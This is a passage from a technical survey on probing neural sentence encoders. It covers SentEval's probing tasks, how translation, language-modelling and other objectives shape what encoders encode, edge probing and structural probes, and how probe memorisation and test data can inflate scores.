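Averaged vectors predict the subject's number (singular or plural) 82.1% of the time, even though they don't record which noun is the subject. They can do this because an average reflects the majority, and in 75.9% of the test sentences the subject's number is also the more common one in the sentence. For tense, the share is 95.2%.

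The autoencoder's 17.5% on word content, by contrast, is misleadingly low, because the autoencoder was trained to reproduce the same words that the probe fails to identify. Conneau and colleagues suggest that the vector stores these words in a form too complex for the probe to extract.

Zhang and Bowman's explanation, that a random network still mixes each word with its neighbours, may partly account for the untrained encoder's high score. Conneau and colleagues add that random recurrent connections mark the positions of words, but this shouldn't help with "odd man out", where the replaced word can be anywhere in the sentence, and they leave the result unexplained. The score depends heavily on how the network combines its states. The LSTM that used its last state scored 51.1% untrained and 52.0% after learning to translate, both close to chance. The 73% is therefore no evidence that an encoder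 learns from translation which words fit together.

The encoder trained on parse trees scored 95.1% on subject number, above the human limit of 88.0%. That limit is an estimate of how often the labels are right, based on one researcher's check of 200 sentences per task. An encoder that always identified the true subject would therefore agree with the labels only about 88% of the time. The labels came from a parser, and this encoder scored higher because it had trained on the same parser's output and learned to make the same mistakes.

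With only 200 sentences checked, the limit could easily be off by four or five points. An error that size is enough to explain why the translation encoder also exceeds the limit, at 90.3%, but not the parser-trained encoder's seven-point lead.

### Probing scores and practical usefulness

The ten tasks became part of SentEval, a toolkit that also tests sentence vectors on downstream tasks such as classifying reviews and judging how similar two sentences are. Conneau and colleagues compared probing scores with downstream scores across more than 40 sets of sentence vectors. Word content was the only probing task that correlated positively with every downstream task. "Odd man out" and "coordination inversion" had the next most positive correlations. Sentence length correlated negatively with most downstream tasks.

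They conclude that the downstream tasks don't require especially abstract knowledge, and that recognising the words is often enough. The individual scores support this. On movie reviews, averaged word vectors reached 78.2%, close to the 79.2% of the LSTM trained on inference, which was the best training task for downstream use. The parser-trained encoder, which did well on syntax, reached only 65.2%. On one test of sentence similarity, it scored 36.1, compared with 70.2 for the averaged vectors.

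Even so, a correlation across encoders doesn't show that storing more words would improve any of them, because the encoders differ in many ways at once. For example, the parser-trained ones did badly on both word content and most downstream tasks, perhaps because their training had little to do with meaning.

The correlations may not be stable either. In *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages*, Eger, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2020) ranked seven encoders on nine probing tasks and found that the rankings changed with both the type of probe and the amount of training data. SentEval's standard 100,000 training sentences gave some of the least stable results, and a simple linear classifier with 10,000 sentences gave the most stable.

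They then used about that much data for Turkish, Russian and Georgian, and found that the links between probing and downstream scores differed from language to language. Sentence length correlated positively with downstream scores only in English, and negatively only in Georgian. The best predictor overall was subject-verb agreement, which is not among SentEval's ten tasks, and even this correlated positively in only 7 of 12 cases. Seven encoders are few for such comparisons, but the results are a reason not to choose an encoder by its probing scores.

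### The tasks in 2025 and 2026

Developers of embedding models now mostly test them on practical tasks. *EmbeddingGemma* (2025), which introduces a small embedding model from Google, reports results on 162 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB). These tasks include document search, grouping texts by topic and matching translations, but no probes for grammar. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) also uses practical tasks, and compares each model's scores on the original data with those on a harder version.

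Researchers still try to explain these scores by what the vectors contain, but they don't always need linguistic labels. In *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance*, Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026) studied 25 embedding models on five MTEB tasks. Among other things, they measured how much the nearest neighbours of paired texts, such as a sentence and its translation, overlap. Correlations between their measures and task performance were as high as 0.97.

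Researchers still use the ten probing tasks to study how language models work. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) applied several of them to every layer of five models with about seven billion parameters each, including Llama-3-8B. They also estimated each layer's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways its vectors vary. In most of the models, this dimension peaked between layers 6 and 20 of 32. Around the peak, probes became worse at predicting length and word content, while their scores on "bigram shift", "odd man out" and "coordination inversion" reached or approached their maximum.

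Studies that compare language models with brain activity use the tasks in a similar way. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) uses linear probes to apply them to each layer. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) translates four of the tasks into French and Chinese and relabels examples where translation changes the answer, as it does for sentence length.

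Some researchers still use the tasks to compare sentence encoders. In *Know Yourself and Know Your Neighbour*, Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher (2026) found that a current version of SBERT, a widely used sentence encoder, averaged 65.3% on seven of the tasks. Skip-thought, from 2015, averaged 77.4%, and plain averages of GloVe vectors 64.5%. SBERT is trained to place sentences with similar meanings close together, which probably does little to preserve their length or the shape of their grammatical trees.

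Their own encoder averaged 81–82%, but it receives a parse tree with every sentence, which gives it an advantage on the syntactic tasks. The average leaves out word content, which they consider an outlier because it has 1,000 possible answers and recent models do badly on it. Their encoder scored between 25% and 44% on this task, compared with 87% for averaged GloVe vectors. Word content correlated best with practical usefulness in 2018.

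## What the training task teaches an encoder: translation, language modelling and other objectives

Conneau and colleagues' encoders used only a few architectures, but their probing scores varied widely with the training task. Most training tasks supply no grammatical labels, so any grammar a probe finds is a by-product of learning something else. Researchers wanted to know which tasks, or training objectives, produce vectors that encode the most grammatical information. They started with translation, where grammar ought to matter because a system needs to tell an English passive from an active sentence to translate it well.

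### Syntax in translation encoders

*Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?* (Shi, Padhi and Knight, 2016) studied LSTM systems that translate English into French or German. The systems had no attention, so the decoder had to work from the encoder's final state, which had 1,000 numbers per layer.

A first test used 10,000 English sentences labelled as active or passive, 9,000 of them to train a linear probe. On the rest, the probe scored 92.8% with vectors from the English-French encoder and 82.7% with vectors from an autoencoder. Always answering "active" would score 82.8%. Yet the autoencoder could reproduce its input almost perfectly, so its vectors must contain the difference between active and passive in some form that a linear probe can't extract.

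The full experiment used five kinds of label. Three describe the whole sentence: its voice, its tense (past or not), and the sequence of its largest constituents. The other two describe each word by its part of speech and the smallest constituent that contains it. For comparison, Shi and colleagues also trained a parser that writes out parse trees, whose encoder should capture plenty of syntax, and two autoencoders, one on normal sentences and one on shuffled ones, which should capture little. Probes for voice and tense scored about 95% on the translation encoders and the parser, but no better than the majority baseline on the autoencoders. For the other three labels, all the encoders beat that baseline, and the translation encoders scored far higher than the autoencoders.

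The word-level labels were easier to decode from the lower of the two layers, and the sentence-level labels, especially tense, from the upper. A probe restricted to the ten most useful units predicted voice and tense almost as well as one with all 1,000. It did much worse than the full probe on parts of speech, so the translation encoders seem to spread part-of-speech information over many units.

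Next, they froze each encoder and trained a new decoder to produce the sentence's parse tree from the vector. Such a decoder can learn a good deal of parsing by itself, so Shi and colleagues rely on comparisons between encoders. The table covers the 569 test sentences for which every system produced a tree with the right number of words. F1 combines the share of predicted constituents that are correct with the share of correct constituents that the system found.

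| The encoder's training task | Constituents (F1) | Correct parts of speech (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Copy shuffled English | 58.7 | 54.3 |
| Copy English | 70.9 | 68.0 |
| Translate into German | 85.4 | 85.3 |
| Translate into French | 86.6 | 87.1 |
| Write parse trees | 93.8 | 96.0 |

These figures overstate how well the translation encoders perform. The 569 sentences average 12.5 words, about half the average for the whole test set, and fewer than half of all the trees from the translation encoders had the right number of words.

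Most kinds of parsing error were at most about three times as common with the translation encoders as with the parser. The exception was "sense confusion", in which a word gets the wrong part of speech and the phrase around it is parsed wrongly as a result. For example, one decoder mistook the preposition "beyond" for an adverb, so the prepositional phrase was missing from the tree. The parser made about 0.06 such errors per sentence. The English-French encoder made more than 16 times as many, and they were its most common kind of error. The vectors therefore preserve the overall structure of a sentence better than the exact use of each word.

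### Word structure

Morphology is the internal structure of words, such as the endings that mark number, gender or tense. In *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017) probed translation systems for morphology in Arabic, German, French and Czech. The systems had attention and two encoder layers, and were trained on TED talks. The probes had one hidden layer and predicted either a word's part of speech or its full morphological tag. The Arabic data contain almost 2,000 different morphological tags.

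The form of the input made the largest difference. A word-based system learns a separate vector for every word, while a character-based system computes the vector from the letters. For the Arabic-English encoder, switching from words to characters raised part-of-speech accuracy from 80.31% to 93.66%, and accuracy on full tags from 67.66% to 81.66%. The translations also improved. Arabic attaches its definite article to the front of the noun and marks many plurals with a suffix, so a character-based system can infer a lot about an unseen word from its letters. In an Arabic-Hebrew system, part-of-speech accuracy rose by 37.6 points for unseen words, compared with 14.3 points overall. The gain was smaller for more frequent words.

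Probes also did better on the first layer than on the second, although the second layer improved the translations. Belinkov and colleagues suggest that the first layer mainly represents word structure and the second mainly represents meaning. But Zhang and Bowman later found that probes also predicted part-of-speech tags better from the first layer of an untrained LSTM than from the second, so the difference between layers may come from the architecture rather than from learning to translate.

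Belinkov and colleagues trained translation systems on the same Arabic sentences with English, German or Hebrew translations. The encoder trained with English translations produced the best representations, and the one trained with Hebrew produced the worst. This is surprising because Hebrew is related to Arabic and has a similarly rich morphology, so one might expect a system that translates into Hebrew to learn the most about Arabic word structure.

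One explanation is that English is the easiest target language, so systems that translate into it are better and have better representations. An Arabic autoencoder trained to test this explanation reproduced its input extremely well but had worse representations than the translation encoders. This suggests that a better system does learn more about word structure, but only if it is translating rather than copying.

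The published paper also compared encoders with decoders, and the authors later replaced these results. Zhang and Bowman cite the original finding, that encoders learn more about word structure than decoders, as a reason for probing only encoders. In the corrected version, the gap is small. Probes for Arabic parts of speech scored 89.62% on the encoder of the Arabic-English system and 86.71% on the decoder of the English-Arabic one. (The labels here came from an automatic tagger, and the probes agreed with these more often than with the human labels behind the 80.31% above.)

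Without attention, the decoder's score fell only to 85.54%, but the encoder's fell to 74.10%. This is probably because attention lets the decoder use the encoder's state at every word, which trains the encoder to keep each word's properties in that word's state. Without attention, only the final state has to be useful to the decoder.

### Word meaning and the amount of text

In a companion study, Belinkov and colleagues compared part-of-speech tags with semantic tags, which make finer distinctions of meaning. In "Sarah bought herself a book", "herself" is reflexive, while in "Sarah herself bought a book" it adds emphasis. The two uses share a part of speech but have different semantic tags and different Spanish translations (*se* and *misma*).

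Giving each word its most frequent semantic tag is right 82.0% of the time. Probes on the first layer of a four-layer encoder averaged 87.8%, and probes on the fourth layer averaged 88.2%. The encoder's use of context therefore adds almost six points, whereas for part-of-speech tags it added almost nothing over the same most-frequent-tag baseline. The gain from layer 1 to layer 4 is small, though statistically significant for every target language except Chinese. It is largest for tags that depend on a wide context, such as those that mark whether "and" joins two clauses or two words.

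This study also weakens the surprising result about target languages. Its systems had about ten times as much training text as those in the morphology study, and scores differed by only about half a point when the target was Arabic, Spanish, French or Russian. Scores were slightly lower with Chinese. When Belinkov and colleagues cut the training text to 200,000 sentences, the differences grew to one or two points, sometimes slightly more. The advantage of English over Hebrew may therefore largely reflect how well each system had learned to translate from a small corpus.

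### The lazy encoder

Bisazza and Tump (2018), in *The Lazy Encoder*, disagreed more fundamentally. They argued that a single score for a morphological tag hides what the encoder has learned, because the tag combines several properties. They trained French-Italian, French-German and French-English systems on the same 1.3 million French sentences, and used separate linear probes for number, gender and tense.

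They also noticed that the usual procedure lets a probe memorise the label of each word in its training data, because every occurrence of a word has the same vector in the encoder's input layer. To measure this, they randomly split the vocabulary in half and gave each half a different label. A linear probe predicted these meaningless labels with 86% accuracy and a nonlinear one with 98%. In their real experiments, they therefore kept every word in the test data out of the probe's training data.

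Under this rule, probes on the input vectors did no better than the majority baseline on any of the three properties, even for frequent words. Probes could decode all three from the top layer of the encoder, where the vectors reflect context. Memorising may therefore have inflated some earlier scores for word vectors. It can't easily explain the differences between target languages in the Arabic study, though, because the probes there saw the same Arabic words in each case.

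The target language made a major difference only for gender. Gender was easiest to decode from the French-Italian encoder, harder from the French-German one, and hardest from the French-English one, although the French-English system had the highest translation score. Italian nouns often have the same gender as their French counterparts, German nouns often don't, and English nouns have no grammatical gender.

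French and Italian are also closely related in other ways, so Bisazza and Tump created an artificial Italian in which every word with a gender ending took its masculine form. The system translated into this language slightly better than into real Italian, but French gender became much harder to decode from its encoder. A probe might get a noun's gender from a neighbouring article, such as *la* in *la pomme*, but that clue is equally available with either target language, so the drop must come from the training objective. Bisazza and Tump conclude that an encoder learns a grammatical property mainly to the extent that it can transfer the property directly to the translation.

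This fits the result for active and passive sentences, since French and German mark that difference too. It also helps explain why better translation doesn't always mean more decodable grammar. Training a single system to translate into all three languages raised gender accuracy from 68% to 77% on average, but slightly lowered the translation scores.

### Four objectives on the same text

Zhang and Bowman compared translation with language modelling, which none of these studies does. They trained LSTMs of the same size on news text with four objectives: translation into German, language modelling, skip-thought and autoencoding. Their corpora had 1, 5, 15 or 63 million sentences, but only the two smallest included translations.

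Besides part-of-speech tags, their probes predicted supertags from Combinatory Categorial Grammar (CCG). A supertag states what a word has to combine with. In "she ran the office", "office" has the tag N, for noun, and "the" has NP/N, which means that it takes a noun on its right and forms a noun phrase (NP). "Ran" has (S\NP)/NP: it takes a noun phrase on its right, then another on its left, and forms a sentence (S). The tags nearly determine the analysis:

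- the + office: NP/N + N → NP
- ran + the office: (S\NP)/NP + NP → S\NP
- she + ran the office: NP + S\NP → S

In "she ran", the verb needs nothing on its right, so its supertag is S\NP. A past-tense verb that takes an object has a different supertag but the same part of speech. The data contain 1,327 supertags and only 45 parts of speech.

The table shows the percentage of correct tags for encoders trained on 5 million sentences, using the better of each network's two recurrent layers. The last two columns give the scores of probes trained on 1% of the labelled sentences.

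| Objective | Parts of speech | Supertags | Parts of speech, 1% | Supertags, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language modelling, both directions | 96.6 | 92.6 | 94.0 | 83.0 |
| Translation | 96.0 | 92.2 | 92.9 | 81.2 |
| Language modelling, forward only | 94.7 | 84.0 | 92.1 | 74.3 |
| Skip-thought | 94.3 | 88.6 | 86.0 | 75.1 |
| Autoencoding | 92.1 | 83.7 | 81.1 | 68.7 |
| None (untrained) | 93.7 | 85.4 | 74.5 | 60.9 |
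| List of most frequent tags | 89.9 | 71.6 | 81.8 | 62.3 |

Bidirectional language modelling scores highest in every column. Trained on 1 million sentences, it beat translation trained on 5 million and skip-thought trained on 63 million. Zhang and Bowman suggest that this is partly because a language model must make a prediction at every word, which resembles tagging, whereas the other objectives train the encoder only through the decoder's output. Skip-thought gained the most from extra text and was still improving at 63 million sentences.

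The lead over translation is only about half a point when the probe has all its training data, and between one and two points when it has 1% of it. Direction matters much more for supertags. A supertag often depends on the words to its right, which a forward-only language model has not processed. Such a model scores lower than an untrained bidirectional network. Comparisons of objectives can therefore easily mislead if one encoder has access to only half the context.

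### Why an untrained network scores well

When the probes were trained on all the labelled data, the untrained LSTM was only about 3 points behind the best language model on parts of speech and 8 points behind on supertags. Zhang and Bowman attribute this to the probes memorising which combinations of neighbouring words go with which tags. Their probes had a hidden layer of 1,000 units and learned from tens of thousands of sentences, so they could memorise many combinations. Short combinations often recur in the test sentences, so a probe can do well even if the network is untrained. Supertags depend on more of the sentence, and longer combinations recur less often, which probably explains the larger gap.

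With 1% of the data, the probe is trained on only a few hundred sentences, so most word combinations in the test set are new. Neighbouring words then lower accuracy, because they change the same word's representation from one context to the next. In the untrained network, part-of-speech accuracy fell from 79.1% on the word vectors to 74.5% on the first recurrent layer and 68.7% on the second. With all the data, the first recurrent layer reached 93.7%, compared with 90.2% for the word vectors. A trained language model presumably gives similar states to words with similar grammatical roles, so a probe needs far fewer examples.

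Zhang and Bowman's neighbouring-word test supports this explanation. Nearby words were easier to identify from the untrained states than from any trained ones, so the untrained states contain what a probe would need to memorise. This accounts for the high scores with plenty of data. It also accounts for the collapse, because knowing exactly which words are nearby helps little when the combination is new.

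The test doesn't prove that the tagging probes used the neighbours' identities, but the collapse is hard to explain otherwise. Bisazza and Tump's random labels show the same effect more clearly, since a nonlinear probe scored 98% on them even though there was no pattern to learn.

### Objectives that need labels

Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, widened the comparison to objectives that need human annotation. They trained twelve networks with the ELMo architecture on the same Penn Treebank text, one as a language model and the others on eleven different labelled tasks, such as tagging parts of speech or naming the dependency between two words. They then trained linear probes on a weighted mixture of each network's layers to test it on nine target tasks.

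Language modelling had the best average score, 66.5, but supertagging and labelling dependencies both reached 66.1. The worst objective, finding the parts joined by a conjunction, scored 56.9, not far above the untrained network's 54.4. For a single target task, a closely related objective was usually better than language modelling. For example, labelling dependencies in the treebank was the best preparation for labelling them in web text.

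When Liu and colleagues instead probed an ELMo language model trained on 800 million words of news, the average rose to 78.9. This twelve-point gain from more text is much larger than the differences between the leading objectives. Language modelling's main advantage is therefore that it needs no labels and can use all the text available. On the small treebank, the language model's best single layer was its input layer, which processes the letters of one word without any context, so the model had apparently learned more about individual words than about sentences.

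Liu and colleagues also compared published models, but they acknowledge that they didn't control for differences in training text, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the objective. BERT's base version averaged 84.1 on their tagging and related tasks, the original ELMo 81.6, and OpenAI's first transformer language model 75.0. OpenAI's model reads only from left to right, which probably hurt it, but it was also trained on lower-cased text, so it couldn't use capital letters to recognise names. BERT was trained on about four times as much text as either of the others.

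### Function words

In *Probing What Different NLP Tasks Teach Machines about Function Word Comprehension*, Kim, Patel and colleagues (2019) tested what encoders learn about function words, such as prepositions, conjunctions and articles, which contribute more to a sentence's structure than to its topic. They built nine tasks by altering existing sentences and having people judge the results. In four of the tasks, a probe decides whether a text is acceptable. For example, "Rooms very clean but smelled very fresh" is unacceptable because "but" needs a contrast. In the other five, a classifier decides whether one sentence entails another. For example, "with a single jerk the man's head tore free" entails "the man's head tore free from a single jerk".

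All seven objectives used the same LSTM architecture, but each had its own dataset. The table gives average accuracy and the accuracy on three of the tasks. In the "sentence boundary" task, the probe decides whether a text without punctuation has been split in the right place.

| Objective | Training examples | Average | Negation | Sentence boundary | Spatial words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language modelling | 30.3 million | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
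| Natural language inference | 393,000 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| CCG supertagging | 38,000 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| Translation | 3.4 million | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Predicting words like "because" between clauses | 151,000 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Matching captions to images | 592,000 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Skip-thought | 4 million | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.40 |
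| None (untrained) | – | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.54 |

Language modelling again scored highest, but it had almost 800 times as many training examples as supertagging, which scored within two points of it. The table doesn't show which objective would do best with equal data. But more data didn't reliably help, since skip-thought had 4 million examples and did no better on average than an untrained encoder.

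Training can even make an encoder worse. Training on captions and training with skip-thought both reduced the score for spatial words from 0.54 to 0.40. For the preposition "below", Kim and colleagues found that the caption encoder was right in 7 of 11 cases where the word described a position, but in none of the 6 where it had an abstract meaning, as in "incomes below 125 percent". The encoder trained on inference got 7 of the positional cases and 3 of the abstract ones right. These numbers are tiny, but the pattern makes sense because pictures can show positions but not abstract relations.

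The encoder trained on natural language inference did well on negation, but this result calls for more caution. For the five tasks with sentence pairs, Kim and colleagues trained the final classifier on the inference dataset that this encoder had already learned from, which probably gave it an advantage. Each task also has only about 400 examples, so a difference of two or three points may be due to chance.

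### Encoders and decoders trained as pairs

By 2019, some form of language modelling had become the usual objective, and researchers began asking which form was best. BERT and its successors learn to fill in hidden words using the context on both sides, which is called masked language modelling. Most large language models instead learn to predict the next word from the preceding ones, which is called causal language modelling. In newer usage, models of the first kind are called "encoders" and those of the second "decoders", even though no translation is involved.

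In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained matched pairs of encoders and decoders with between 17 million and 1 billion parameters. The two models in each pair had the same size, training recipe and data, which ran to as many as 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). They differed only in their objective and the direction of attention.

Encoders were better at classification and document search, while decoders were better at text-generation tasks. On MNLI, a standard test of natural language inference, an encoder with 150 million parameters scored 89.2%, while a decoder with 400 million scored 88.2%. Further training with the other objective didn't close the gap. After 50 billion extra tokens of masked training, the 400-million-parameter decoder scored 41.4 on document search, still below the original encoder's 42.2. Encoders also predicted gender-neutral pronouns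 more often than decoders trained on the same text.

Reading in both directions therefore still helps with classification and search, but no single ranking of objectives holds for every task. Weller and colleagues measured performance on practical tasks and didn't probe for grammar, so their results don't show which model makes syntax easier to decode. They also didn't train on translation or skip-thought, so the rest of the 2018 ranking remains untested at this scale.

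*Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025) reports that, with 100 billion tokens of training text, models learned more from the same amount of data under causal training, and that causal training followed by masked training produced better encoders than masked training alone. Weller and colleagues attribute this to the smaller amount of text. A causal model learns from every word, but a masked model learns only from the hidden ones, which were 30% of the total for most of their own training. They argue that this disadvantage disappears with enough text, and in their experiments encoders trained only with masking did better. Zhang and Bowman made much the same point in 2018 to explain why language models beat translation encoders.

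The order of objectives also matters for encoders that have already finished their main training. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) further trains English and French versions of ModernBERT, a recent masked encoder. Switching to causal training for a while before returning to masked training produced better encoders than using masked training throughout.

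## Classifiers trained on spans of text: edge probing

Part-of-speech tags and supertags apply to single words, but many linguistic labels apply to a phrase or a pair of phrases. In "I eat strawberry ice cream", for example, the label that marks the last three words as the thing eaten relates that phrase to the verb. In *What Do You Learn from Context?*, Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) designed one probe for all such labels, which they call edge probing. They treat each annotation as a labelled edge in a graph, attached to one or two spans (stretches of consecutive words).

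An edge probe receives only the vectors inside the spans, so it can use information about the surrounding words only if the encoder has stored it in those vectors. A probe on a whole-sentence vector may use information from anywhere in the sentence.

### From spans to a label

The frozen encoder turns the five words of the example into vectors e₀ to e₄. The annotation supplies two spans, [1, 2) for "eat" and [2, 5) for "strawberry ice cream". Words are counted from 0, and a span stops just before its second number.

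The probe first projects each vector down to 256 numbers:

eᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ = A⁽ᵏ⁾eᵢ + b⁽ᵏ⁾

Here k is 1 for the verb's span and 2 for its argument's span. Each span has its own matrix, so the probe can extract different information from the verb and the argument.

Spans differ in length, so the probe next pools each one into a single vector. It gives every word a score, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted sum:

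zᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ = w⁽ᵏ⁾ · eᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾

aᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ = exp(zᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾)

r⁽ᵏ⁾ = Σᵢ aᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾eᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾

The sums run only over words in the span. "Eat" is alone in its span, so its weight is 1. If "strawberry", "ice" and "cream" had scores of 0, 1 and 2, their weights would be 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, and the pooled vector would come mostly from the vector for "cream".

Finally, a small network with two layers (an MLP) reads both pooled vectors and gives each possible label ℓ its own probability:

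h = MLP([r⁽¹⁾, r⁽²⁾])

P(ℓ) = σ(Wh + b)_ℓ, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

There are 66 labels for semantic roles. Training pushes the probability of the correct one, A1 (the thing acted on), towards 1 and the probabilities of the other 65 towards 0. The probabilities don't have to add up to 1, because in some tasks several labels are true at once. The probe doesn't receive the vector for "I", so if it uses the fact that "eat" already has a subject, the encoder must have recorded that fact in the vectors the probe does receive.

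### The tasks

Tenney and colleagues used eight standard annotation tasks plus a harder set of coreference examples based on the Winograd schema test. In these examples, grammar alone doesn't determine what a pronoun refers to.

| Task | Sentence | Spans | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | The important thing about Disney is that it is a global brand | brand | Noun |
| Constituents | Same sentence | is a global brand | Verb phrase |
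| Dependencies | Atmosphere is always fun | Atmosphere; fun | Subject |
| Named entities | The Disney sentence | Disney | Organisation |
| Semantic roles | Mary pushed John | pushed; Mary | Agent |
| Semantic proto-roles | It endorsed the White House strategy | endorsed; It | Was aware, existed afterwards |
| Coreference | The Disney sentence | Disney; it | Same thing |
| Winograd coreference | Characters entertain audiences because they want people to be happy | they; Characters | Same thing |
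| Relations | The burst has been caused by water hammer pressure | burst; pressure | Effect and cause |

Proto-roles break a role such as "agent" into separate properties, for instance whether the participant was aware of the event. Two datasets, SPR1 and SPR2, cover them.

### What context adds

The study compared ELMo and BERT with two other encoders. CoVe comes from an English-German translation system and has GloVe vectors attached, and GPT is OpenAI's first transformer language model. Each encoder had its own lexical baseline.

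Context raised the average F1 score from 69.1 to 78.1 for CoVe, from 75.4 to 84.4 for ELMo and from 73.0 to 84.4 for GPT. For BERT-base the score rose from 75.1 to 86.3, and for BERT-large from 75.2 to 87.3. The GPT and BERT scores use a learned mixture of all layers, which scored one to three points higher than the top layer combined with the word vectors. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019) later used the same tasks to rank BERT's layers.

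In the table, "gap closed" is the gain from context divided by the distance between the lexical baseline and 100.

| Task | ELMo, lexical | ELMo, full | Gap closed | BERT-large, lexical | BERT-large, full | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 90.4 | 96.7 | 66% | 88.1 | 96.9 | 74% |
| Constituents | 69.1 | 84.6 | 50% | 69.0 | 87.0 | 58% |
| Dependencies | 80.4 | 93.9 | 69% | 80.2 | 95.4 | 77% |
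| Named entities | 92.0 | 95.6 | 44% | 91.8 | 96.5 | 57% |
| Semantic roles | 74.1 | 90.1 | 62% | 76.5 | 92.3 | 67% |
| Coreference | 75.3 | 84.0 | 35% | 75.7 | 91.4 | 65% |
| Proto-roles (SPR1) | 80.1 | 84.8 | 24% | 79.6 | 85.8 | 30% |
| Proto-roles (SPR2) | 82.1 | 83.1 | 6% | 81.6 | 84.1 | 14% |
| Winograd coreference | 54.3 | 53.5 | −2% | 53.0 | 61.4 | 18% |
| Relations | 55.7 | 77.8 | 50% | 56.2 | 82.4 | 60% |

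Tenney and colleagues conclude that context helps much more with syntax than with meaning. For ELMo, context added about 15 points on constituents and 14 on dependencies, but only 5 and 1 on the two proto-role datasets and nothing on the Winograd examples. The best evidence comes from the semantic role task, where core roles, such as agent, follow the grammar closely, while non-core roles, such as purpose or cause, depend more on meaning. ELMo's lexical baseline scored about the same on both (74 and 75), but context added 19.0 points for core roles and only 8.8 for non-core roles.

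Relations gained 22 points even though they are semantic, apparently because a keyword often reveals the answer, as "caused" does in the example. Giving the lexical baseline an unordered list of the sentence's words closed more than 70% of its gap with ELMo.

BERT-large fits the conclusion less well. Context added 15.7 points on ordinary coreference, slightly more than the 15.2 it added on dependencies. The researchers added BERT in a revision of the paper, but their general conclusion still cites coreference as a semantic task that gains little from context. The conclusion holds better for proto-roles. BERT-large's score of 61.4 on the Winograd examples has a margin of error of about six points either way, so it doesn't settle much.

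As with Liu and colleagues' comparison of published models, the scores don't show why one encoder beats another. Tenney and colleagues could rule out one explanation for GPT's scores, that it had learned from books while most of the test sentences came from news and the web. A copy trained on ELMo's news corpus scored only 0.15 points higher on average.

### Nearby words and random weights

To separate the effect of nearby words from that of distant ones, Tenney and colleagues added a convolutional layer to the lexical baseline, which gave the probe access to one or two words on either side of each word. With one word on each side, the probe closed 72% of the gap between the lexical baseline and the full ELMo, and with two words it closed 79%. The two-word version matched ELMo on constituents but stayed further behind on coreference, proto-roles and non-core roles, so ELMo's modest gains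 on those tasks came largely from distant words.

These percentages measure how well the tasks can be solved from local context. They don't show that 79% of what ELMo encodes is local, because the convolutional layer, unlike ELMo, learned from the task's labels.

ELMo carries some information over long distances. Its F1 score for labelling dependencies fell by only 7 points as the number of words between a word and its head rose from zero to eight, while the convolutional baselines' scores fell rapidly.

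One baseline kept ELMo's word vectors but used random, untrained weights in all the layers above. It clearly beat the lexical baseline, as one would expect from Zhang and Bowman's results, but the learned weights accounted for more than 70% of ELMo's improvement over the lexical baseline.

### The annotators supply the spans

In every task, the probe receives the correct spans. It has to label "strawberry ice cream" as the thing eaten, but it doesn't have to work out that these three words form a phrase or that the phrase belongs to "eat". In the dependency task, the probe likewise receives each word's head and only has to name the link. A high score therefore shows that the vectors help to label a structure, but not whether the structure could be found from them. Tenney and colleagues accept this because they want to isolate individual phenomena, and they warn against comparing their scores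 with those of systems that also have to find the spans.

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether a model's word vectors encode a sentence's whole dependency tree. Their probe learns a matrix B so that the squared distance ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² between the vectors of any two words approximates the number of links between those words in the tree. In "The chef who went to the store was out of food", an example from the blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, "chef" is one link from "was", while "store" is four links away despite being right next to it. Connecting all the words with the smallest total distance gives a predicted tree. This tree contained 82.5% of the true links for BERT-large, 77.0% for ELMo and 59.8% for a random LSTM on ELMo's word vectors, while linking each word to the next recovered 48.9%. The distances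 don't give the labels or direction of the links, so the structural probe complements edge probing, which tests for labels. A second matrix, trained to predict each word's depth in the tree, can supply the direction.

### Memorisation in the test data

Edge probing was also criticized for its test data. In *Can Edge Probing Tests Reveal Linguistic Knowledge in QA Models?*, Ray Choudhury, Bhutani and Augenstein (2021) fine-tuned BERT, training its weights further on four question-answering datasets, and ran four edge-probing tests before and after. They expected the scores to rise, because answering questions often requires knowing who did what and whom a pronoun refers to.

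The scores hardly changed after BERT was trained on SQuAD, a question-answering dataset. It still scored 81.2 on coreference, and its score on semantic roles fell from 81.1 to 79.9. When BERT was trained on random answers instead, its question-answering score fell from 81.9 to 7.4, but its coreference score only fell to 78.9.

The questions may not have required the grammar, so the researchers turned to Quoref, a dataset whose questions are meant to require coreference. They removed every question that their shortcut tests flagged, more than half of the total. On the rest, a fully fine-tuned model scored 38.4, and a model with a frozen encoder, in which only the final question-answering layer was trained, scored 6.8. Yet coreference probes scored 83.1 and 81.7 on the two encoders, a difference within the margin of error.

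Ray Choudhury and colleagues blame the test data. They wrote a rule that looks up an item's label in the training data and guesses randomly if the item is new. The rule uses no vectors, but it scored 88.7 on parts of speech and 78.1 on coreference. In the coreference data, 78.3% of the pairs don't corefer, so a probe that always answers "no" would score only about three points below BERT.

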